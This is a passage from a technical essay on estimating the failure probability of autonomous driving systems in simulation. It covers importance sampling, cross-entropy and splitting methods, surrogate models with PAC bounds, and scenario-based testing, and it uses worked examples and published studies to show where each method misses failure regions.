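Let q be a second probability model, the sampler, which makes dangerous disturbances more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

P_fail = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ}·(p(x)/q(x))·q(x) dx

This is now an average over disturbances drawn from q. The tester therefore draws N disturbances from q, runs them and calculates

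P̂ = (1/N)·Σ w(xᵢ)·1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If q makes a hard cut-in 100 times as likely as p does, a crash after a hard cut-in counts as a hundredth of a crash. As long as q gives a positive probability to every failure that can occur under p, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals P_fail.

The variance of the estimate is

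(E_q[w²·1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] − P_fail²)/N

where E_q is the average over disturbances drawn from q. If q equals p, every weight is 1, and we get the plain Monte Carlo error from the section on sampling. The best possible sampler would draw only failures, in the same proportions as they occur under p. Every weight would then equal P_fail, and a single run would give the exact answer. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, nobody can build this sampler without already knowing P_fail, but a tester can try to get close to it.

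### A second failure region

Suppose the disturbance is a single number that follows a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails if the disturbance exceeds 4. The failure probability is then 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a typical error of 10%.

If we instead draw the runs from a bell curve centred on 4, half of them fail. The weight w is exp(8 − 4x), or 0.0003 at x = 4. The average of w² over all runs, counting non-failures as zero, is 5.5 times P_fail², so the relative error is √(4.5/N). Reducing the error to 10% takes about 450 runs, 7,000 times fewer than before.

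Suppose the system also fails when the number is below −4. The true probability doubles to 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, but the sampler centred on 4 draws a number below −4 only once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ runs. The 450 runs still give an estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, and the error bar calculated from them is still about 10%.

The estimate is still unbiased. If we repeated the test often enough, a run would eventually fall below −4, count as at least 26 billion crashes, and help pull the long-run average up to the correct value. Getting the error down to 10% this way would take about 10¹⁷ runs, far more than plain sampling needs, but nothing in the 450 results shows this.

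The problem is easy to fix once somebody knows about the second region. With half the runs centred on 4 and half on −4, about 450 runs are enough again. For a black box, however, nobody has a list of the failure regions. A driving system might fail when a car cuts in hard, and also when low sun shines into the camera. A sampler that has learned to produce only hard cut-ins would give a precise estimate that leaves out the low-sun failures.

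The tester could add plain runs as a check. By the 3/p rule, the tester would need about 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure below −4. That is far fewer than 3.2 million, but about 200 times the 450 runs that seemed to be enough.

### The cross-entropy method

In practice, the tester has to learn a good sampler from simulator runs. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

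1. Choose a family of samplers with adjustable parameters, such as bell curves with different means, and start with the one closest to p.
2. Draw a few thousand disturbances from the current sampler and run them.
3. Pick out the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%.
4. Fit the sampler to these runs, using the weights p/q to correct for how often the current sampler draws them.
5. Repeat until the most dangerous runs are actual failures. Then draw new runs from the final sampler and calculate P̂.

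The name comes from the quantity that step 4 minimises, which measures how poorly the sampler matches the distribution of failures.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied this method in 2018 to a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California, with the ego vehicle and five other cars. They tested two neural-network drivers, one that used lidar and one that also used camera images. The disturbance consisted of about 500 numbers. Most were parameters of the network that controlled the other cars, so the sampler could change how those cars drove as well as where they started. The sampler learned to generate scenarios in which the other cars boxed in the ego vehicle and those behind it drove 20% faster.

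A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 s. The learned samplers produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For the lidar driver, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, and it fell most for the rarest events.

These gains don't count the runs used for learning. For the lidar driver, the method used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 in total, before the 100,000 runs that produced the estimate. At the 0.14 s threshold, those 100,000 runs were about as precise as 250,000 runs of plain sampling, so plain sampling would have needed fewer runs overall. The camera driver needed only 20,000 learning runs.

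The cross-entropy sampler may also have missed some types of failure. For the camera driver, the cross-entropy estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the cross-entropy estimate was 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 and the plain estimate was 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Missed failures would lower the estimates in this way, but the evidence is weak because the four comparisons use the same runs.

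### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, avoids weights. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasingly dangerous levels of the safety score, ending at failure, then

P_fail = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(fail, given the last level before failure)

A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six steps with a probability of one in ten. The algorithm works as follows:

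1. Draw N disturbances from p and run them.
2. Discard a fixed share of the runs, starting with the safest. The most dangerous discarded run sets the next level. Record what share of the runs are beyond it.
3. Replace the discarded runs with copies of the remaining ones.
4. Change each copy slightly at random and run it again, several times. Keep a change only if the run stays beyond the level, and accept changes that p makes less likely less often.
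5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches failure, then multiply the recorded shares.

In the ideal case, 1,000 independent runs at each of the six levels give a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 19 million runs to achieve the same error. In practice, the method takes more than 6,000 runs because every change in step 4 needs another run.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. They connected its software to the CARLA simulator and varied the weather as well as the speeds, positions and behaviour of five other cars. They counted a time to collision below 0.1 s as a failure.

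In simulation, OpenPilot failed in about one of every 10,000 ten-second runs, or once in 1,250 miles. This isn't a crash rate for real OpenPilot cars, because the simulation left out the human driver who supervises the system on the road and the radar that most of the cars have.

Splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold for the rarest events, but plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as an importance sampler. The variance was about 100 times smaller than with plain sampling, even after they gave plain sampling extra runs to match the computation used for splitting.

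The failures were also useful to engineers. In one, the sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner used that information poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either part alone would not have exposed this fault.

Splitting can miss failure regions too. All later runs descend from the first N, so if none of those leads towards a particular kind of failure, small random changes may never reach it. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the failures found depend on the number of runs and on how well the random changes explore.

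### Why long runs make the weights unstable

In importance sampling, the weight of a run is the product of one factor for each random number whose distribution differs between p and q. A long run with many road users can have so many of these factors that the estimate becomes useless.

Suppose a disturbance consists of 200 numbers, such as one car's accelerations over 20 seconds, but only one of them matters. The system fails if that number exceeds 4. A perfect sampler would change only this number and need 450 runs to estimate the failure probability with a 10% error. A learned sampler is never perfect, so suppose it also shifts each of the other 199 numbers by a fifth of a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies the average of w² by exp(0.04), or about 1.04. Together they multiply it by about 2,900, and the same accuracy takes 1.6 million runs, half as many as plain sampling needs. With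 ten such cars, there are 1,999 irrelevant numbers and the factor is about 10³⁴.

The estimate also tends to be too low. In the example with 200 numbers, the irrelevant shifts multiply a typical run's weight by about 0.02, while a few runs have enormous weights that bring the average back to 1. Until the tester draws one of those runs, the estimate is too low and looks more precise than it is.

O'Kelly and colleagues dealt with this by letting the sampler shift the average of each network parameter by at most 0.01. This kept the weights under control, but it also limited how many dangerous runs the sampler could produce.

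### Dense reinforcement learning

Another solution is to leave nearly all the random numbers alone. If q treats a manoeuvre exactly as p does, its factor in the weight is 1. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to interfere with traffic only at critical moments. At each time step, the simulator does the following:

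1. It estimates which nearby car is most likely to cause a crash within about a second, and with which manoeuvre.
2. If there is no such car, everyone drives normally.
3. Otherwise, the network chooses a probability ε for the dangerous manoeuvre. The car's other manoeuvres share the remaining 1 − ε in their normal proportions, and all the other cars drive normally.

The network learns by reinforcement learning. It gets a penalty for each crash that grows with the crash's weight, so it learns to make crashes common without giving any of them a very large weight. "Dense" means it learns only from critical moments. This excluded 99.8% of the time steps in 400-metre tests on a two-lane motorway.

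In those tests, the simulated driving system crashed about once in 6 million runs in normal traffic. With the network, it crashed in 0.3% of runs, 20,000 times as often. The number of tests needed to measure the crash rate to within 30% fell from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. This reduction was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the crashes had unequal weights. On 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

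Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware among virtual cars on two test tracks. They reached the same precision with 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that normal virtual traffic would have required over 20 million tests on each track, and their headline figure of up to 100,000 times faster comes from this comparison.

They call the estimate unbiased because it has the same mathematical expectation as one from normal simulated traffic. Since ε is always less than 1, every manoeuvre that is possible in normal traffic remains possible. The sampler centred on 4 met the same condition and still gave half the true value, so being unbiased doesn't guarantee that any single estimate is accurate. (Errors in the traffic model also remain, since the weights only convert q back to p.)

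The best evidence that the method works is a direct comparison by Feng and colleagues, who ran 234 million tests in normal traffic and 3 million with the network. The crash rates agreed, both overall and by type of crash. But the tests in normal traffic produced only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate estimated from them is uncertain by about 30% either way. If the network had missed a kind of failure that caused a fifth of all crashes, comparing the overall rates might not have revealed it.

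One version of the method, in which the network learned from traffic it was controlling, underestimated the crash rate even though crashes became much more common during training. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule.

The current version from the University of Michigan uses a model of a human driver in place of the driving system to judge which manoeuvres are dangerous. Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that a human driver would then crash, and make the manoeuvres with the highest results more common. The simulator therefore needs no information about the driving system. But this calculation gives no reason to make a situation more common if a human would easily cope with it, even if the driving system wouldn't.

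In one fault of this kind, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Liu and colleagues found this fault, but if it occurred only once in a million miles, their method might find it no faster than plain sampling.

The estimate of three crashes per thousand miles for Autoware came from about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing. Autoware received the true positions of all objects, so the estimate covers only planning and control. It is also weak evidence of how well the method measures rare crashes, because Autoware crashes often enough for plain sampling to work.

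### Samplers that react to the scene

A sampler can also choose each disturbance based on the current state of the simulation. In SPAIS, the method from *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, a neural network takes the current state as input and sets the mean and spread of the next disturbance. The network only has to learn one rule for a single time step, whereas a conventional sampler needs a separate setting for each of hundreds of disturbance values.

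SPAIS keeps a set of runs and tries to replace each with a new one from the sampler. It always accepts the new run if its weight is larger, and sometimes accepts it if its weight is smaller. For this comparison, the weight includes an extra factor that rises steeply as a run gets close to failure. After each round, SPAIS fits the network to the current set of runs.

The paper compares methods on four systems whose failure probabilities are known from 10 million plain runs each. Every method had 50,000 runs per trial. One of the systems is a pendulum that a controller tries to balance upright, and it can fall to the left or to the right. This is a real version of the example with two failure regions:

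| Method | Pendulum: average error | Car at a pedestrian crossing: average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | −39% (± 99%) | +15% (± 36%) |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% (± 5%) | −22% (± 11%) |
| SPAIS | −4% (± 6%) | −2% (± 13%) |

The cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, whereas SPAIS found both. The cross-entropy estimates were about half the true probability in all ten trials, and they varied so little that repeating the test would only have made a tester more confident in the wrong answer.

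For the car at the crossing, SPAIS was about as precise as a million plain runs while using about 20 times fewer runs, including those used for learning. But the scenario had one pedestrian, and the car's driving system was the simple car-following formula from the section on behaviour models. For a new system without 10 million plain runs to compare against, nobody could tell whether SPAIS had found every kind of failure.

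### A guarantee for a limited number of runs

The usual error bar depends on the weights that happened to occur, which is why it can be far too small. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that also allows for failures the tester hasn't seen. They draw a share α of the runs from a learned sampler and the rest from p. The weight can then never exceed 1/(1 − α), since q(x) is always at least (1 − α)·p(x). With confidence 1 − β,

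P_fail ≤ P̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term covers rare failures that may be missing from the sample.

For the bound to hold, the runs must be independent draws from one fixed sampler. The runs used for learning therefore don't count, and the bound doesn't apply to SPAIS, which keeps changing its sampler. The tester must also be able to calculate p(x) and q(x) for every disturbance, and must choose between p and the learned sampler only once per run. If the tester chose again at each of 200 time steps, with a 10% share for the learned sampler, the largest possible weight would be 1.4 billion instead of 1.1.

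The bound is correct but useless in the example with two failure regions. With 450 runs, half of them plain, its last term alone is 3.8% at 95% confidence, 600 times the true failure probability. In general, using the bound to show that the failure probability is below some value t takes at least 8.6/t runs, while plain sampling takes only 3/t if no failures occur. For a target of one in a million, that means at least 8.6 million runs instead of 3 million.

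The bound is more useful when failures are common and the tester wants a precise figure. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a cruise control that fails in 0.8% of cases and a small drone that fails in 1.4%. For the cruise control, the bound approached the true value much faster than the standard bound for plain sampling. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. Crashes on the road are far rarer than either of these failures.

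Large savings therefore depend on assuming that the sampler covers all the important failures. A tester can support this assumption with engineering knowledge or repeated searches, but the 450 results in the example can't confirm it.

### What practitioners think

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports how 21 practitioners at one car company assessed 17 research papers on testing. One of the papers estimated how often a driving system fails in car-following traffic, using subset simulation with an improved way of making the random changes. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

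The practitioners had the same concern about the other papers. Even simple scenarios need many parameters, and the practitioners found it unclear which ones the researchers had varied and how they had handled the resulting number of combinations. Song and colleagues report opinions from a single company rather than measurements, but those opinions fit the experiments, in which the largest savings came from changing only one car at a time at a few critical moments.

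## What does verifying a cheaper approximation of the simulator show?

A surrogate model is a function fitted to simulator runs. The simulator may need half a minute to simulate a cut-in, while a surrogate approximates the result almost instantly. A tester can therefore evaluate the surrogate millions of times and, if it is simple enough, prove properties of it. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, use a surrogate because they consider it intractable to check the simulator itself. How close a run comes to a crash depends on behaviour models and a simulator that "cannot be expressed by explicit functions".

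The surrogate is a different function from the simulator, so a proof about the surrogate supports conclusions about the simulator only if the tester can bound how far the two differ.

### Fitting a surrogate to the cut-in

In the cut-in from the first section, the robustness of a run is the gap minus the distance the ego vehicle needs. Suppose a tester doesn't know the formula for that distance and can only run the simulator. The usual procedure is:

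1. Run a few chosen disturbances and record the robustness of each run.
2. Fit a cheap function to the results.
3. Use this function to predict robustness everywhere else.
4. Run the simulator where the prediction is uncertain or close to zero, add the result and fit the function again.

A common choice for step 2 is a Gaussian process, which gives a standard deviation with every prediction. It needs an assumption, the kernel, about how closely the results of two disturbances x and x′ are related. The squared exponential kernel is

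k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−r²/2)

where s is the typical size of robustness and r is the distance between the disturbances, in units that the tester chooses. Let y be the list of results so far, K the table of k values for every pair of runs, and k(x) the list of k values between a new disturbance x and each run. The predicted mean and variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the results so far. The variance is zero at any disturbance the tester has already run and rises towards s² far from all runs.

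Suppose the tester has run all four combinations of gaps of 20 and 40 m with closing speeds of 10 and 20 m/s. With s = 20 m, and one unit of r equal to 20 m of gap or 10 m/s of speed, the predictions for four new cut-ins are:

| Gap | Closing speed | Predicted robustness μ | Standard deviation σ | \|μ\|/σ | True robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 15 m/s | −9.2 m | 3.5 m | 2.6 | −6.3 m |
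| 30 m | 15 m/s | 2.0 m | 4.9 m | 0.41 | 3.8 m |
| 40 m | 15 m/s | 12.8 m | 3.5 m | 3.7 | 13.8 m |
| 60 m | 20 m/s | 5.8 m | 14.8 m | 0.39 | 16.7 m |

One rule is to next run the scenario with the smallest |μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations between the prediction and a collision. Here that is the cut-in at 60 m, because the prediction there is so uncertain. The cut-in at 30 m scores almost the same because it is close to the boundary between crash and no crash.

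To find the most dangerous run instead, a tester can choose the disturbance with the smallest μ − λσ, where a larger λ shifts the choice towards unexplored disturbances. This is a form of Bayesian optimisation. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) searches for critical scenarios using a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel and scores such as time to collision.

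### A band of gaps that the surrogate misses

Now suppose the driving system has a fault. When the gap is between 30.75 and 31.25 m, the other car falls between the ranges of two detectors, so the perception system loses it and the ego vehicle drives into it without braking.

The tester has run cut-ins at gaps of 30 and 32 m with a closing speed of 10 m/s, and both ended safely. From these runs, the Gaussian process predicts a robustness of 17.7 m at a gap of 31 m, with a standard deviation of 3.5 cm. This prediction is about 500 standard deviations from a collision, so the rule above will practically never select this gap.

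If gaps follow the bell curve from the first section, the band causes a crash in 1.3% of cut-ins, and gaps that are too short cause a crash in 0.4%. Verifying the surrogate would reveal only the crashes caused by gaps that are too short.

The standard deviation of 3.5 cm depends on the kernel's assumption that robustness changes smoothly, which no run has tested between 30 and 32 m. A rougher kernel, s²·exp(−r), allows more abrupt changes and gives a standard deviation of 4.5 m at the same gap, but a collision is still almost four standard deviations away.

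### Failure probability from a fitted boundary

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses the rougher kernel and needs to know only whether each run passed or failed. Its surrogate predicts a number between 0 (pass) and 1 (failure), and a prediction of 0.5 marks the failure boundary. Each round adds three runs:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain;
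- one near the predicted boundary;
- one inside the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to the probability model p(x).

The choice of the first two also favours likely disturbances, but less so as the search goes on. At the end, the program lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two inputs. It then estimates the failure probability as the share of the total probability at grid points classified as failures.

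The paper tests this on three artificial problems with known answers, using 999 runs for each. For comparison, it fits the same surrogate to runs chosen uniformly at random:

| Test problem | Separate failure regions | Error with the three rules | Error with random runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | 1 | 0.7% | 26% |
| Squares | 2 | 0.7% | 17% |
| Mixture | 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

Exploration is essential because without it the search can refine one failure region and never find the other. In a smaller test on the two squares with 90 runs, the error was 94% when the program chose runs only near the predicted boundary and 3.6% when it used all three rules.

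The practical case was a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The inputs were the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach, and a flight simulator produced the images. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so random sampling would have produced about six failures in as many images.

The runs prove that the detector fails on those 571 simulated images. The 0.58% probability follows only if the fitted boundary is correct, and the method gives no limit on the boundary's error. About 17,000 random images would measure the same probability to within about 10% without the surrogate. That check would be worthwhile for a system awaiting certification.

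### A proof with a bounded error

Li and colleagues do put a limit on the surrogate's error. Their method, which the group later extended into a tool called QuantiVA, works as follows:

1. Draw random settings for a traffic scenario, such as the other car's speed and the density of fog. Run them in the CARLA simulator and record the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user.
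2. Train a small neural network f to predict this distance.
3. Compare f with the simulator on K random settings. The largest difference is λ*.
4. Use a proof tool for neural networks to check that f − λ* is at least 0.1 m for every permitted setting.

The required number of settings is

K ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/η) + 1)

With confidence 1 − η, the network's error then exceeds λ* in at most a fraction ε of settings. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. Li and colleagues chose ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, which requires sampling 1,582 settings.

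If step 4 succeeds, we can say with 99.9% confidence that, in the simulator, the ego vehicle stays at least 0.1 m from everyone else in at least 99% of random runs of this scenario. The settings for these runs are drawn from the same distribution as the K settings. The K settings should not have been used to train the network, because a network fits its training runs better than others. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* makes the general point that a bound for one fixed choice does not automatically cover a choice made from the data.

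Li and colleagues tested LAV, a driving system built on neural networks, in five scenarios at two locations each. The proof succeeded in three of the ten cases: one with emergency braking and both in which the car follows a pedestrian. In the other emergency braking case, the proof tool found a setting for which the network predicted a comfortable 5.5 m, but the proof failed because λ* was 6.9 m. In one of the cut-in cases, λ* was only 0.4 m, but the proof failed because the network itself predicted a collision.

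A single odd run can determine λ*. In one of 3,000 runs behind a pedestrian, LAV stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, and λ* was 13.4 m. The large λ* had exposed a real fault. After Li and colleagues discarded that run and retrained the network, λ* fell to 0.7 m. Discarding one run in 3,000 hardly matters for a guarantee that allows exceptions in 1% of cases. For a much stricter guarantee, it could remove the failures that should count.

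The surrogate does not make the probability statement stronger. Step 4 can succeed only if the car kept its distance in all K comparison runs. By the zero-failure rule from the section on sampling, 1,582 such runs alone show with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.44%, a tighter bound than 1%.

The surrogate is useful mainly for showing how predicted safety varies with a scenario's settings, which an engineer could not learn from a count of passed runs. Li and colleagues divided the ranges of two settings into a 20 × 20 grid and calculated how unsafe the network's predictions were in each cell. In one cut-in case, the predictions were safest when the other car was fast and started far ahead.

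### How fast runs move apart

Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, approximate how sensitive a car's motion is to its starting state. They treat the logic that switches between manoeuvres, such as cruising and changing lanes, as a white box. The motion within each manoeuvre is a black box. For each manoeuvre, their program looks for two numbers C and γ such that two runs starting a distance d apart are never more than

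d·C·e^(γt)

apart after t seconds. It works as follows:

1. Simulate the manoeuvre from 10 to 20 random starting states.
2. For every pair of runs and every moment, calculate the logarithm of how many times their distance has grown.
3. Find a straight line over time that lies above all these points. Its slope is γ and its starting value is ln C.
4. Simulate one run from the permitted range of starting states and draw a tube around it, wide enough under the bound to contain every other run from that range.
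5. If the tube contains no collision, the whole range is safe. If it partly overlaps with a collision, split the range and repeat with narrower tubes.

For example, with C = 1 and γ = 0.1, the tube for starting positions within 1 m of the simulated one extends 2.7 m to each side after ten seconds. Halving the range of starting positions halves the tube's width. The positions where one manoeuvre can end become the starting range for the next.

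The program took about three and a half minutes on a laptop to verify an overtaking manoeuvre in which the other car started about 15 m ahead. It found a collision when the other car started about 5 m ahead.

This method gives a stronger guarantee than the PAC one, but it is conditional. If the learned bound is correct for every pair of starting states, no permitted start leads to a collision in the simulator. When the bound was learned from more than 20 runs and tested on 1,000 new ones, it held at over 99.9% of the tested points. That is good evidence for the bound on the smooth vehicle models that Fan and colleagues used, but the theorem requires the bound to hold everywhere, and a collision could occur where it fails.

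The narrow band of gaps violates the condition. If two cut-ins have gaps of 30.74 and 30.76 m, the ego vehicle brakes in only one of them. After one second of braking at 6 m/s², the two runs are 3 m apart, which is 150 times their initial distance. If the starting gaps differ by only a millimetre across the edge of the band, the factor is 3,000, and smaller differences give larger factors, so no finite C is large enough. Engineers could add the band to the white-box logic as a switch only if they already knew about it.

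### Surrogates that only choose the tests

A poor surrogate does less harm if it is used only to propose tests, which are then run in the simulator to find failures. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta use a simplified logical model of a motorway to generate sequences of lane changes, then run these in CARLA and check the safety property on the CARLA run. The simplified model of the driving system therefore doesn't have to cover everything the real one might do. A monitor also checks whether the run contained the intended sequence, since a pass in a different situation is weak evidence about the intended one.

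Neural networks can serve the same purpose for more complicated systems. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) trains a world model on records from a driving program's trial-and-error learning. Given a new test, such as a parking layout, the model generates several possible runs step by step and estimates how likely a failure is. The method then runs the tests with the highest estimates in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, it found on average 29% more new failures than the best competing surrogate in a parking task, and 79% more for a small simulated car called DonkeyCar.

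The training records can be out of date, because the program keeps changing while it learns. When Xu and colleagues repeated 4,547 of the recorded parking tests with the finished program, 71 failures had become passes and 20 passes had become failures.

The approximation can also be a simpler simulator, as in multi-fidelity methods, which combine fast, simplified models of a system with detailed ones. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs detailed simulators with ones that skip the sensor data and simplify the physics, which makes a test 1.8 to 4 times faster. The two kinds of simulator agreed on whether a test failed in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a path planner. But nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

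SimFusion therefore trains a classifier to predict where the two simulators will agree. Its search uses the cheap simulator where agreement is likely and the detailed one elsewhere. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, with equal search time for each method:

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate that predicts the danger score | SimFusion |
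| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crosses (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cuts in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

In the cut-in scenario, the failures found with the surrogate covered only 17% of the known failure types, compared with 100% for SimFusion. These figures exclude the time spent collecting training data, which was 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini.

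SimFusion is a good way to find failures, but its passes are weak evidence of safety. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and in the lane-change scenario 16% did.

A cheap simulator can still help to estimate a failure probability, through the control variates that Luo and colleagues used to combine real and simulated drives. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, explain that such an estimate remains unbiased even if the cheap model is wrong. With the simulators in SimFusion, the saving would probably be small. If joint failures made up 1.7% of scenarios for each of the two driving systems, the correlation between failures would be at most about 0.24. Control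 variates would then reduce the variance by less than 6%. (This is a rough figure, because some of the scenarios came from a search instead of random draws.)

### Has the difficulty only moved?

A sceptic can object that surrogates only replace one hard question about the black-box simulator with another. The tester has to ask whether the surrogate is accurate everywhere, rather than whether the simulator ever produces a crash.

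The objection is right for anyone who wants certainty. Every method above that extends a result to every disturbance, including those nobody has run, relies on an assumption that the runs cannot confirm. For a Gaussian process, that assumption is the kernel. For DryVR, it is the bound on how fast runs move apart.

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) assumes instead that the tested vehicle performs like a weighted average of several known vehicle models. If none of those models loses the other car at a gap of 31 m, no weighted average of them does either. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) extends its error bound to vehicles outside the assumed set, but the bound must then account for how far outside the set they are.

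The objection is weaker for a statement about probabilities. A bound that allows exceptions in 1% of cases can still be useful for road safety, because it applies to one scenario, which may be rare. If hard cut-ins are as rare as in the example from the section on behaviour models, a failure rate of at most 1% would limit the crashes they cause to a thirtieth of the human crash rate in Michigan. This holds only if the tester drew the settings as often as they occur in real cut-ins, and every other scenario needs its own bound. A PAC guarantee that allows one exception in a million would take almost 16 million runs.

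The tester can also measure the surrogate's error instead of assuming that it is small. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, include an estimator that combines surrogate results with real runs. The idea rests on an exact identity:

P_fail = P(surrogate predicts failure) + P(simulator fails, surrogate predicts a pass) − P(simulator passes, surrogate predicts failure)

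The tester can calculate the first term from millions of surrogate evaluations and estimate the other two from simulator runs. In the example with the narrow band, the first term is 0.4% and the correction is 1.3%. The tester needs only about 220 random runs for a 95% chance of hitting the band at least once. If the band caused one crash in a million cut-ins, the same chance would require three million runs.

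Renganathan and Booth also draw some runs from the ordinary distribution p, so that their method eventually samples everywhere. They write that it therefore "won't miss any failure regions", which is true in the limit of infinitely many runs, but they aim to use only hundreds.

How much a surrogate saves therefore depends on the number of inputs and on whether the results change abruptly. The cut-in formula is a quadratic function of two inputs. Such a function has up to six coefficients, so six well-chosen runs can determine it exactly. With 200 inputs, a quadratic function can have 20,301 coefficients, and a real driving system is unlikely to be quadratic. Fitting a Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs. The PAC formula doesn't contain the number of inputs, but a network that fits badly has a large λ*, and then the proof fails.

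If the simulator's results jump, a failure can lie between two runs, however close together they are. A surrogate then does not reduce the number of runs the 3/p rule requires.

All of these experiments keep the number of inputs small by fixing a scenario and varying only a few numbers. There were two inputs in the runway study, up to about ten in SimFusion and 24 in the parking task. Having few inputs makes the surrogate practical, but its results apply only to the fixed scenario.

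## Can a catalogue of scenarios stand in for all of driving?

A surrogate model or a directed search usually works on one scenario at a time, such as a cut-in with a few adjustable numbers. In scenario-based testing, testers build a catalogue of the situations a driving system will meet, vary the numbers in each, and accept the system if it handles them all. This would be good evidence of safety if the catalogue left out nothing important. Testers can measure how thoroughly they have varied the numbers within a scenario, but they have no agreed way to measure how many kinds of scenario are missing.

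### From a sentence to a test

Much of the vocabulary comes from PEGASUS, a German research project. It aimed to replace impractical distance-based testing by dividing the continuous space of possible tests into manageable parts, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Scenarios have three levels of detail, which *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) defines roughly as follows (the examples are invented):

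| Level | Content | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car from the next lane cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges or probabilities | Gap of 5 to 60 m, closing speed of 0 to 20 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap of 20 m, closing speed of 13 m/s |

In the notation from the first section, a concrete scenario is a single disturbance x, apart from any random numbers the simulator draws. A logical scenario is a set of permitted disturbances, often with a probability model p(x).

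PEGASUS also sorts the contents of a scenario into six layers. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) lists them as the road, fixed infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather and other environmental influences, and digital information such as maps. The layers help engineers notice what they have left out, such as roadworks in a cut-in scenario whose third layer is empty.

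Testers usually take the parameter ranges from recorded traffic. For their cut-in scenario, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and fitted a distribution to the gaps and relative speeds. If a tester sets the range to include 99.9% of these recordings, only about 12 cut-ins fall outside it, so the limits of the tested range depend on a handful of unusual drivers.

Some exclusions are deliberate. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) evaluates only events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also leaves out situations that are not yet dangerous, such as a vehicle ahead whose load looks likely to fall. The association leaves anticipating such dangers to competition between companies, so a system gets no credit for keeping well back from the load.

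ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 34502, sets out the whole process as an international standard:

1. State the safety properties that the tests should demonstrate.
2. Specify the relevant space of scenarios.
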